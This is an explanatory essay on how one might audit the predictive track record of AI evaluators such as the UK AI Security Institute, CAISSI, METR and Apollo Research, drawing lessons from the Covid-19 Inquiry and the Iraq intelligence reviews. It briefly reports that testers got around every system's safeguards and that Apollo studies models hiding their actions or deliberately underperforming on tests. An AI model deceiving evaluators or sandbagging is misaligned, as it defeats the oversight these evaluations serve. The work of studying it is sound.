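# Auditing the track record of AI safety institutes and evaluators

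## Who the AI evaluators are and what auditing their record means

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks. Third-party evaluators, which sit outside both government and the companies that build the systems, run their own tests or review developers' claims about risk. Ministers, security agencies and company boards rely on both, since few of them could test a large AI model themselves. Auditing the track record of institutes and evaluators means comparing what they predicted with what happened.

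A recent case shows why someone might want that. On 29 November 2026, the two directors of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its advice to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute's position is that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems. The next day, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G-20 countries to reach a deal in 2027.

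A prime minister cannot check such advice directly, but can ask how often the people giving it have been right before. A company board faces the same question when an evaluator reports that a new model looks safe enough to release. In early December 2026, neither could look up the answer, because no AI safety institute or third-party evaluator appears to have published a systematic score of its own past claims.

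### The evaluators and the people who act on their findings

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has tested AI systems since November 2023. Its main public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable of their time. The tests cover subjects including hacking, laboratory biology, persuasion and the safeguards companies build against misuse. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40% of them. AISI's testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried.

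In the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government says that it will use those findings to inform policy, and that they feed into day-to-day work with AI companies, national security partners and other countries' governments. Companies voluntarily use them to strengthen safeguards and decide on releases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. Its record of pre-release testing therefore covers only the systems that companies agreed to share.

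The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. It began as an AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit includes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessments of foreign systems. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release. The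 centre has also assessed Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download; NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of one, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Less information has become public since then. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reports that, according to two former officials, the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it.

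CAISSI still does some public work. It helped the data company Scale AI build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale then tested roughly 30 models on it (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In late November, CAISSI opened a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the help an AI system gives a person beyond what they could already do. Guidance on measuring uplift is useful to other testers, but it contains no claims about particular systems that an auditor could later check.

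Both institutes belong to a ten-member network that governments set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The group has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and now concentrates on the science of testing. It writes guidance for evaluators and has published three joint testing exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed every member's documented role in those exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no sign in the record that they ran any models. Before crediting or faulting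 the network for a finding, an auditor would have to establish which members produced it.

Among the third-party evaluators, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. AISI has adopted the method for some of its own tests. Apollo Research looks mainly for deception, such as a model hiding what it is doing or deliberately performing badly in a test. Developers often cite such outside findings in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their confidential information. The published findings may therefore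 be a skewed sample of what the evaluators concluded.

### What counts as a prediction

Most of what these bodies publish is evaluation, by which Adan and colleagues mean empirically testing AI models and systems to find out what they can do, how safe they are and what risks they pose. An evaluation describes what the testers found under the conditions of the test. A forecast is a statement about what will happen, while a projection is about what would happen if certain conditions held. Projections need more care than forecasts because events can differ from a projection without proving it wrong.

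A calculation from the Covid-19 pandemic makes the difference concrete. In late 2020 the British government was considering whether to relax social distancing over Christmas. Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*, work out what that would cost. Let R be the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and let γ be the rate at which people stop being infectious. While most of the population can still catch the disease, t days at a given R multiply the number of infections by exp(γ(R − 1)t). Suppose that R is 2 during t₁ days of relaxation and 0.8 during t₂ days of lockdown afterwards. Infections return to their starting level when the two effects cancel:

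t₂ = −t₁ (R₁ − 1)/(R₂ − 1) = t₁ × 1/0.2 = 5t₁

A projection that each day of relaxation requires five days of lockdown could still be right if the country stayed shut, or if people met less than expected and R reached only 1.5. An auditor must establish whether the projection's conditions held before asking whether the projected result followed.

AI evaluators seldom label their statements so clearly. When AISI wrote that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months, it was describing past results, and it added that the report "should not be read as a forecast". That warning is fair, but the government also said the report would help the UK stay ahead of fast-changing risks, which it can do only if the past trend reveals something about the next year or two. If the institute doesn't say how long it expects the trend to continue, readers will make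 their own projections, and nobody will be accountable for them.

Evaluations also contain another kind of implicit prediction. When a board reads that a model failed to complete a dangerous task, it infers that customers will not get the model to complete the task either. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to consider whether a test is meant to measure or predict a real-world outcome, or only to measure an abstract concept. But it treats the interpretation of results as outside its scope. Most of the auditable claims are made in moving from a test score to a judgment of danger, and this is the step with the least agreed practice.

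Some advice sounds worrying but makes no prediction. AISI told Burnham that, as of November 2026, there was no reliable proof that today's safety methods would work on more powerful systems. That statement would still be true if the methods later turned out to work. The institute also said it is "plausible" that current trends will lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years, which is compatible with almost any outcome. An honest audit would have to report how much of a body's advice made no testable prediction, alongside how the testable predictions turned out.

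A track-record audit compares all the predictions a body made over a period, or a fair sample of them, with what happened. This avoids relying on memory, since critics remember the misses and the body remembers its hits. The audit should also include reassuring predictions, because an evaluator that called every system dangerous would never miss a dangerous one, but its warnings wouldn't help anyone tell dangerous systems from safe ones.

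### Auditing the evaluator rather than the company

The word "audit" already has another use in AI policy. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean that outsiders with secure access to a developer's confidential information rigorously check what it claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against the standards that apply to them. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest, which is not yet feasible, could rule out significant deception by the company.

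An audit like that checks whether the company's claims about itself are true and whether it meets the standard. Testing a model is narrower still and examines what one system can do. A track-record audit examines the tester or auditor. Similarly, in finance, an accountant examines a firm's books. Counting how many firms collapsed within a year of a clean report from that accountant is a separate job that needs different evidence.

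Brundage and colleagues recommend funding independent analysis of audit quality and creating an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Such a body could catch auditors who cut corners or depend too heavily on the companies that pay them. It would not necessarily find out whether their judgments were correct, since an evaluator can follow every procedure with full access and still be wrong about what a system will do once millions of people use it. Staff of METR and Apollo Research are among the paper's authors, so some of the people who helped draft these standards would also be subject to them.

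### Two groups that have looked back on their advice

Evidence on how track-record audits work has to come mostly from other fields. One source is the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a group of experts chosen to suit each emergency and chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser and chief medical officer. SAGE first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. Its modelling subgroup, the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling-Operational (SPI-M-O), met five days later and then at least weekly through 2020, growing to around 50 modellers from universities and the public health agency. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, who contributed to the subgroup's work, describe how it answered ministers' questions. Civil servants turned each question into one that a model could answer, at least two teams worked on it independently, and the subgroup then agreed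 a consensus statement. It also issued weekly estimates of the reproduction number, and short- and medium-term projections. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues mention that the subgroup later compared outcomes with its modelling as an extra check, which is more than AI evaluators have so far done in public.

The other comparison group is the analysts who write US National Intelligence Estimates. An Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a question such as another country's weapons programme. A senior officer at the National Intelligence Council usually leads the drafting, the agencies argue over the text and can record their dissent in it, and the Director of National Intelligence approves the result. The main conclusions, called key judgments, come first, where a president or member of Congress will read them. Most Estimates stay secret for years.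 The best known, the October 2002 Estimate on Iraq's weapons, was badly wrong.

Both groups resemble AI evaluators in the ways that matter most for an audit. Specialists advise powerful people who cannot check the work, part of the evidence is confidential, and the advice can change the outcome it concerns. A warning that hospitals will fill may prompt a lockdown that prevents it. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems that AISI and its American counterpart had found in pre-release tests. If no harm follows, a naive scorer would count the warning as a false alarm.

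The comparison is weaker when it comes to how many outcomes are available to check claims against. SPI-M-O could repeatedly compare its projections of hospital admissions with the real figures within weeks. AI evaluators produce plenty of test results, but the events that would settle their most serious claims are rare or have never occurred, and a score based on a handful of events is a poor measure of skill.

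A subtler difference is how quickly the subject changes. By one measure the pandemic moved far faster than AI does, with infections in Britain doubling about every three days in March 2020. But it was the same disease from week to week, so modellers could learn from one week's error and do better the next. An AI model may be obsolete before its evaluators can correct their errors about it. Brundage and colleagues note that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Reassurance about the safeguards on a company's model also goes out of date quickly, since the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models match the cyber ability of closed models released only four to seven months earlier.

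AI evaluators are in one respect easier to audit than epidemiologists or spies, because anyone who keeps a copy of an old model can test it again. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do, partly because better scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and split up tasks) can improve the same model's performance. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on one software benchmark by almost 40% over a minimal set-up. An auditor in 2028 could download DeepSeek V4 Pro, which will still be available, give it the latest tools, and see how much the tests of April 2026 had missed.

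## What the inquiries into Covid-19 advice and Iraq intelligence examined

Governments usually review expert advice through official inquiries, which open after a bad outcome to establish what went wrong. Britain opened one into its response to Covid-19, and Britain and the United States had each earlier reviewed their intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The investigators explained in detail how advisers had reached their conclusions, but they could not say how often those advisers were right.

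### How an inquiry proceeds

An inquiry begins with a political decision. ObiterJ's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), a post on a legal blog, reports that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in May 2021. Heather Hallett, a former Court of Appeal judge, chairs it under the Inquiries Act 2005. After a public consultation, she asked Johnson to change the draft terms of reference, which set out what the inquiry may investigate, and she received the final version in June 2022. Johnson therefore had the final say on the scope of an inquiry that would examine his decisions more closely than anyone else's.

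Then the inquiry gathers evidence, starting with written requests. A former deputy chief medical officer answered a request dated 14 October 2022 with a 222-page statement, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published. If someone refuses a request, the chair can order them to testify or hand over documents, and disobeying without a reasonable excuse is a crime. According to the BBC, more than 7,000 documents from the period, including WhatsApp messages and private diaries, had become public by the time the inquiry reported on political decisions.

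At the public hearings, lawyers question witnesses under oath. People and organisations with a strong interest in the outcome can also make submissions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a submission arguing that SAGE, the government's emergency science group, exists to advise and that elected politicians decide, a distinction that the slogan "following the science" had obscured.

The chair then writes a report. Before she criticises anyone significantly in it, she must warn them and give them a chance to respond. She cannot rule on civil or criminal liability. The report goes to Parliament with recommendations, and the government replies to them, as it did in March 2026 (UK government, 2026).

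Hallett's report on political decision-making (Module 2) took until 20 November 2025 to appear, five years and eight months after the first lockdown. It drew on oral evidence from 166 witnesses, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). By then the whole inquiry had cost nearly £200 million, and most of its reports were still to come.

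### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found about scientific advice

Module 2 directs most of its criticism at the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication day, Hallett summarised their response as "too little, too late". The full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), found that SAGE provided high-quality advice under intense and sustained pressure. SAGE was designed for short emergencies, yet it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, often unpaid.

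That praise rests mainly on the calibre of SAGE's members, its speed, and the way competing teams challenged each other's models. Hallett did not score SAGE's predictions, and in the most important weeks its scientists badly underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College London epidemiologist whose modelling helped shape the government's strategy, told MPs in June 2020 that the epidemic had been doubling every three to four days before lockdown. Scientists had estimated five to six days at the time (Medical Xpress, 2020). Infections that double every three and a half days grow 16-fold in two weeks, while infections that double every five and a half days grow just under sixfold.

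The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that by 13 March it was clear there were several times more cases than previously estimated, and attributes much of the underestimate to limited testing and surveillance. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that the scientists had also been "wrong" to think they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave. Advisers can work well with poor data and still be wrong by a large factor, so readers can infer little about their accuracy from a verdict on the quality of their work.

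Hallett's main criticism of SAGE was that it had no systematic process for ensuring a range of expertise among its members. Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chose the first invitees with SAGE's secretariat, and Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint people who were already "known". Leon Danon, who co-wrote Brooks-Pollock and colleagues' account of pandemic modelling, told the inquiry that modellers from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O. He thought this made the advice less robust. Whitty, however, warned that a group with room for every possible representative would have had less opportunity to debate the science.

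SAGE's official written output was its minutes, which set out a consensus. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching a consensus delayed the advice by two days at most, and Hallett thought the delay worthwhile. But the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the group was. Whitty said the minutes should have marked statements as high or low confidence from the beginning. Without stated confidence levels, it is hard to tell years later whether the advisers were overconfident.

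Advisers also heard little about what happened to their work. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science subgroup, said its advice often seemed to vanish into a "black hole". Ministers tended to mistake projections for forecasts. In autumn 2020 modellers drafted "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which described the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. Ministers used them in public to justify a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, the press and some politicians attacked the modellers for getting their "predictions" wrong.

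Two of Hallett's 19 recommendations deal with who takes part in SAGE. Under them, the Government Office for Science would keep a register of experts willing to serve in an emergency and refresh it through open calls for applications. It would also invite the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments to nominate a few people to attend SAGE from the start of any future emergency. Hallett also wants minutes to state the group's confidence and explain its uncertainties, and officials to tell advisers how they used the advice, but she makes these points in the body of the chapter rather than in numbered recommendations. They would help an auditor most, but the government can overlook them most easily because the inquiry has promised to monitor the recommendations.

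### The claim that 23,000 people need not have died

Module 2's most widely reported finding came from a model. According to the executive summary, modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the actual one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

The figure comes from Ferguson's evidence and from a study that he co-wrote. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) fitted a model of transmission in care homes and the wider community to regional data. It estimated that locking down a week earlier could have cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. The 95% credible interval for the second number was 15,900 to 38,400, which means the model gives a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. Subtracting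 each end from 48,600 gives about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths, a reduction of 21% to 67%. This range does not account for possible errors in the model's assumptions.

On 19 February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, about the claim. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) wrote that his office considered that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the confidence that the modelling could support. He made clear that he was not questioning the inquiry's conclusions about the timing of lockdown.

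The regulator had also found that the executive summary did not make clear that the model moved two measures, and that readers would think it had moved only the stay-at-home order. The government asked people on 16 March to limit their contacts voluntarily, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the modellers had moved both steps a week earlier, which puts the voluntary measures on 9 March. The 23,000 therefore includes lives that an earlier start to the voluntary measures would have saved.

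How many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved depends on how far people had already changed their behaviour before the order. Wood and Wit address this in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* If R, the reproduction number, was already below 1 by 23 March, the epidemic was shrinking before the lockdown began, and moving the order alone would have saved fewer lives. Wood and Wit criticise the kind of model that Knock and colleagues built, arguing that adding realistic detail also adds assumptions, which become harder to check as their possible interactions multiply.

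*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used another model and reported a larger effect, with 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June 2020 if lockdown had begun a week earlier. The two studies use different data and count deaths up to dates a month apart, so their results are not directly comparable. Both estimate that an earlier lockdown would have prevented many thousands of deaths.

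In *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, an article republished by allAfrica, Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who had sat on SPI-M-O, accepted that the inquiry was right to report the majority view that lockdown came a week late. He called the modelled death toll "more contentious", because historians distrust claims about what would have happened otherwise and writing them as equations makes no difference. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, accusing the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). Heneghan had a stake in the dispute, because he had been among the dissenting scientists at a meeting that Johnson held in September 2020 to challenge the official advice.

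In the inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah conceded that "established" was "too definitive". He promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries and said he would publish the letter beside the report. On the second complaint, he replied that the paper by Knock and colleagues had not made clear what the modellers had moved, and that this did not change the position. He wrote that the inquiry had based its finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier on all the evidence, not on one model.

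That defence is reasonable for the main finding but weaker for the number, which many more people will have seen than the discussion of uncertainty in the 800-page report. According to the main text, an earlier lockdown "could have" saved an "estimated" 23,000 lives. The press release used "modelling shows" instead, and the executive summary used "established". Nobody can check the claim against events, because England did not lock down on 16 March. Ferguson had told Prospect, in *Would an earlier lockdown have halved the death toll*, that he made his original estimate "with the benefit of hindsight". An inquiry can therefore make a confident claim that no later audit could settle.

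### What the reviews of Iraq intelligence found

British intelligence on Iraq had lost its caveats in much the same way. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who assess secret intelligence for ministers. In October the American agencies completed their National Intelligence Estimate on the subject in less than three weeks. They had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and in some areas expanding them. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, and their inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

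In February 2004 both governments set up reviews. Robin Butler, a former head of the British civil service, led a five-member committee, which reported in July. President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, which reported in March 2005. Neither body could compel evidence as Hallett could, and both did much of their work in private, but they saw the secret files. The Robb-Silberman Commission judged that the American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. The agencies were partly right about missiles, having correctly judged that Iraq was developing some that exceeded United Nations limits.

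Both reviews traced much of the error to assumptions. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden parts of its programmes from inspectors, so analysts assumed it was still hiding them. According to the Robb-Silberman Commission, they came close to demanding proof that Iraq had disarmed, and interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit their assumption. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies concluded that they were for uranium centrifuges. The Department of Energy's specialists thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use, and the tubes turned out to be for ordinary rockets.

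Butler's committee found that the British assumptions stemmed partly from an earlier mistake, when intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The committee detected a tendency to over-react to such errors, which created a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become the accepted view.

The sources were also poor. The American judgment that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied largely on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence. The CIA did not question Curveball directly until March 2004, a year after the invasion, and soon concluded that his story was fabricated. In Britain, Butler's committee reported that MI6 had withdrawn the reports of one of its main sources on Iraq as unreliable. There were also serious doubts about the material MI6 received through another main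 source.

The Robb-Silberman Commission faulted the intelligence agencies for not making clear how much of their analysis rested on assumption. Butler's committee thought it a serious weakness that the public dossier did not make clear the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings that its evidence was thin. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, and Butler's committee concluded that this claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what kind of weapon it was believed to refer to.

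The American Estimate had several of the features that Hallett later wanted in SAGE's minutes. It gave levels of confidence for its judgements and included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. These features did not prevent the error, but they made it easier to see afterwards who had been wrong and how sure they had been.

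Neither review found that political pressure had led analysts to distort their judgments, but the Robb-Silberman Commission added that analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt about the accepted view. Its finding on pressure relied heavily on the analysts' own accounts, and its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence. As with the Covid-19 inquiry, the government under scrutiny had set the mandate, which in this case excluded a question that much of the public wanted answered.

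### Why failures alone cannot give an error rate

After the Iraq reviews, two former intelligence officials disputed the conclusion that American intelligence was usually wrong. In *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?*, Lowenthal and Marks (2015) accepted that Iraq was an analytic failure but asked readers to consider the larger record. They cited Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, who reviewed the agencies' past successes and failures and found that they had judged events correctly about three times in four. Lowenthal and Marks do not explain how Kerr chose or counted the judgments, or how hard they were, so the figure cannot be treated as an error rate.

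An error rate is the number of wrong judgments divided by the total number of judgments. Suppose one agency gets 20 of 1,000 judgments wrong, an error rate of 2%, and another gets 20 of 40 wrong, a rate of 50%. An inquiry that studied only the failures would have 20 files to read in each case, and could not tell from them that one agency's error rate was 25 times the other's.

The same gap can mislead an inquiry about causes. Suppose that 15 of the 20 failures relied on a single source. An inquiry would naturally recommend that analysts find a second source before reaching a judgment. Whether that would help depends on the successes, as two invented agencies with 1,000 judgments each show:

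| | One source | Several sources |
|---|---|---|
| Agency A: wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Agency A: right | 735 | 245 |
| Agency A: error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Agency B: wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Agency B: right | 85 | 895 |
| Agency B: error rate | 15% | 0.6% |

At Agency A, most judgments rely on one source, and these are wrong no more often than the rest. Requiring a second source would take time and prevent few errors, if any. At Agency B, judgments from one source are 27 times as likely to be wrong as the others, which makes requiring a second source seem sensible. The failures are identical at the two agencies, so an inquiry that examined only the failures would give both the same advice.

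Inquiries look at somewhat more than failures. Hallett's inquiry covered more than two years of the pandemic, including periods when governments did better. Both Iraq reviews also examined other countries, among them Libya, where the intelligence had been better. Still, the investigators chose these cases for their importance or were told to study them, so the cases were not a representative sample of the advice. Inquiries also catch more than one kind of mistake. Advisers on Iraq raised a false alarm, while those on Covid-19 were too slow to warn of a real threat. Both cases involved terrible harm, and a wrong judgment that does little harm is unlikely to lead to an inquiry.

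An AI safety institute could face the same problem. If its testers found no serious danger in a model that someone then used to cause a disaster, an inquiry might learn that the testers had only a week with the model. To know whether a week is too short, the inquiry would need to know how often week-long tests of other models had given the right answer. It would have no obvious reason to ask for the records of those tests.

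### What an inquiry can find that a count cannot

An inquiry is more likely than a count of right and wrong predictions to discover why advice was wrong or missing. John Edmunds, one of the SPI-M-O modellers, told Hallett that the group was slow to model lockdown in detail because it was not clear that such a radical measure was politically acceptable. Someone scoring SPI-M-O's predictions from early March 2020 could mark only the ones it made, and could not learn from them why a crucial one was missing.

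Inquiries can also examine whether decision-makers understood and used the advice they were given. In his evening notes for 22 July 2020, Vallance wrote that Johnson had struggled with "the whole concept of doubling times". That same month, most restrictions in England ended despite advice that this was high-risk. Even a perfect forecast would have been of limited use to a minister who could not follow it or chose to ignore it, and an accuracy score would not show either problem. For a similar reason, Kerr thought usefulness to policymakers was a better test of intelligence than the accuracy of individual judgments.

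A public inquiry can also add legitimacy in a way that a table of scores, however accurate, would not. Bereaved relatives could watch a judge's inquiry into Covid-19 make a former prime minister answer questions under oath. The BBC reported that Larry Byrne, whose father caught Covid-19 and died in a care home during lockdown, sat through nearly every day of the hearings with a photograph of his father.

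Even an inquiry with legal powers depends on what people wrote down at the time. Hallett found that Public Health Wales, the national public health agency, has no comprehensive record of the advice it gave in the crucial early months of 2020. On 12 October, long after the first wave had ended, the Welsh Government adopted a more systematic way of requesting the agency's advice, and the agency then began to produce formal advice notes.

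## Recording predictions when they are made

People misremember their own forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected thousands of predictions from political experts, found that their memories of the probabilities they had given shifted 10 to 15 percentage points towards the actual outcome. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman explain in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010) that an analyst who gave an event a 60% chance will probably remember saying at least 70% if it happened, and perhaps 50% if it did not. They suspect that vague wording makes this worse, because an analyst can honestly remember "could occur" as meaning either "probable" or "improbable".

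An organization that wants others to check its record has to write down its predictions before anyone knows the outcome. AI evaluators publish many statements that later events could contradict, but few are in a form an auditor could use.

### Finding the predictions in an evaluation

Trend estimates are the easiest predictions to spot. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* fitted an exponential curve to past results and reported the doubling time, in months, for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. An auditor can extend the curve to a later date and compare it with the models of that time, but has to guess how far AISI would have extended it.

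Findings that models cannot yet do something can go out of date quickly. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks step by step. No model had completed a range called Cooling Tower until AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had already published results for an earlier version of the same model, so the finding went out of date without a new model being released. The finding was correct when AISI made it, so an auditor would learn nothing by marking it false. An auditor could check an estimate of how long the finding would hold, but evaluators seldom give one.

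Risk ratings are harder to check because "low risk" is compatible with almost any single outcome. When METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged that if trends held, further development would pose low risk from the threats it had examined, such as AI systems speeding up AI research. It based this on an aggressive extrapolation of its time-horizon measure over the next six months, and said it could not rule out a break in the trend. The judgment has a condition and a period, which is more than most risk ratings have. OpenAI rated the same model "High" for capability in biology but not in AI self-improvement, and neither label has a date. METR's "low" has no number, but an auditor could still check whether later models stayed within the extrapolation.

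Claims about safeguards usually describe past attacks. For example, AISI has said that its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. Readers will take this to mean that the next system's safeguards will fail too, and AISI could make that prediction checkable by estimating how many hours of expert work the next break will take. Reassuring results also need to be turned into checkable predictions, because a company whose safeguards withstand a week of expert attack still has to judge whether they will withstand months of attempts by the public.

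Staff at some evaluators also publish dated forecasts under their own names. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions for the end of the year, including a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon on METR's tests, up from just under five hours at the time. Ten months before the deadline, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that the forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Forecasts like these are easy to check, but they are the forecaster's own unless the organisation adopts them.

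Vaguer forecasts need someone to define a test for them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did this for a developer's prediction by defining "powerful AI" precisely enough for events to prove the prediction true or false. But an outsider's definition may differ from what the forecaster meant, and the forecaster can always say so afterwards. It is better for forecasters to write the test themselves when they make the prediction.

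### When the authors say it is not a prediction

SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections, 12 October 2021* (2021) carried the warning "These are not forecasts or predictions". The modellers had allowed for vaccination and school openings and closures, but not for the time of year or future changes in policy or behaviour. AISI writes that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". An auditor who logs either one as a forecast contradicts these explicit statements.

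There are good reasons not to treat such statements as predictions. If the government had tightened restrictions after 12 October, hospital admissions could have fallen below the projection even if the modellers had made no mistake. AISI explains that its estimates of longer time horizons rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and that it fits the curve to a small number of models. Penalising the institute when the curve turns out to be wrong would give it a reason to stop publishing curves. British modellers have already faced something similar, when newspapers treated their worst-case scenarios as failed predictions.

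But people act on these statements however they are labelled. SAGE considered the October projections two days after the date they carry. AISI tracks the rate of progress "to help inform how governments prepare". It also compared two later models with its earlier trends, as one would with a forecast, and reported that both had substantially exceeded them. Without a record, a body can cite its disclaimer if the trend doesn't continue, even though it could have cited its curve if the trend had.

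It is better to record the statement, provided that the log keeps the disclaimer. The entry should call the statement a projection and copy the warning into the conditions. The auditor can then assess how good a guide the trend was for someone who relied on it, without accusing AISI of breaking a promise. Ideally, AISI would add its own forecast beside the curve. It says its evidence does not show how the pace of progress will change, but ministers have to guess anyway, and they know less than AISI's staff do.

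### What "likely" means

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials who had approved the text, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what odds they had meant when they agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

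Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by attaching numbers to words. They started with 11 grades but cut the list to five because they decided the evidence could not justify such fine distinctions. They also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". Kent called his opponents "poets", and one of them accused him of trying to give language a bogus precision. He eventually dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary. Some standard was necessary, though, because Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

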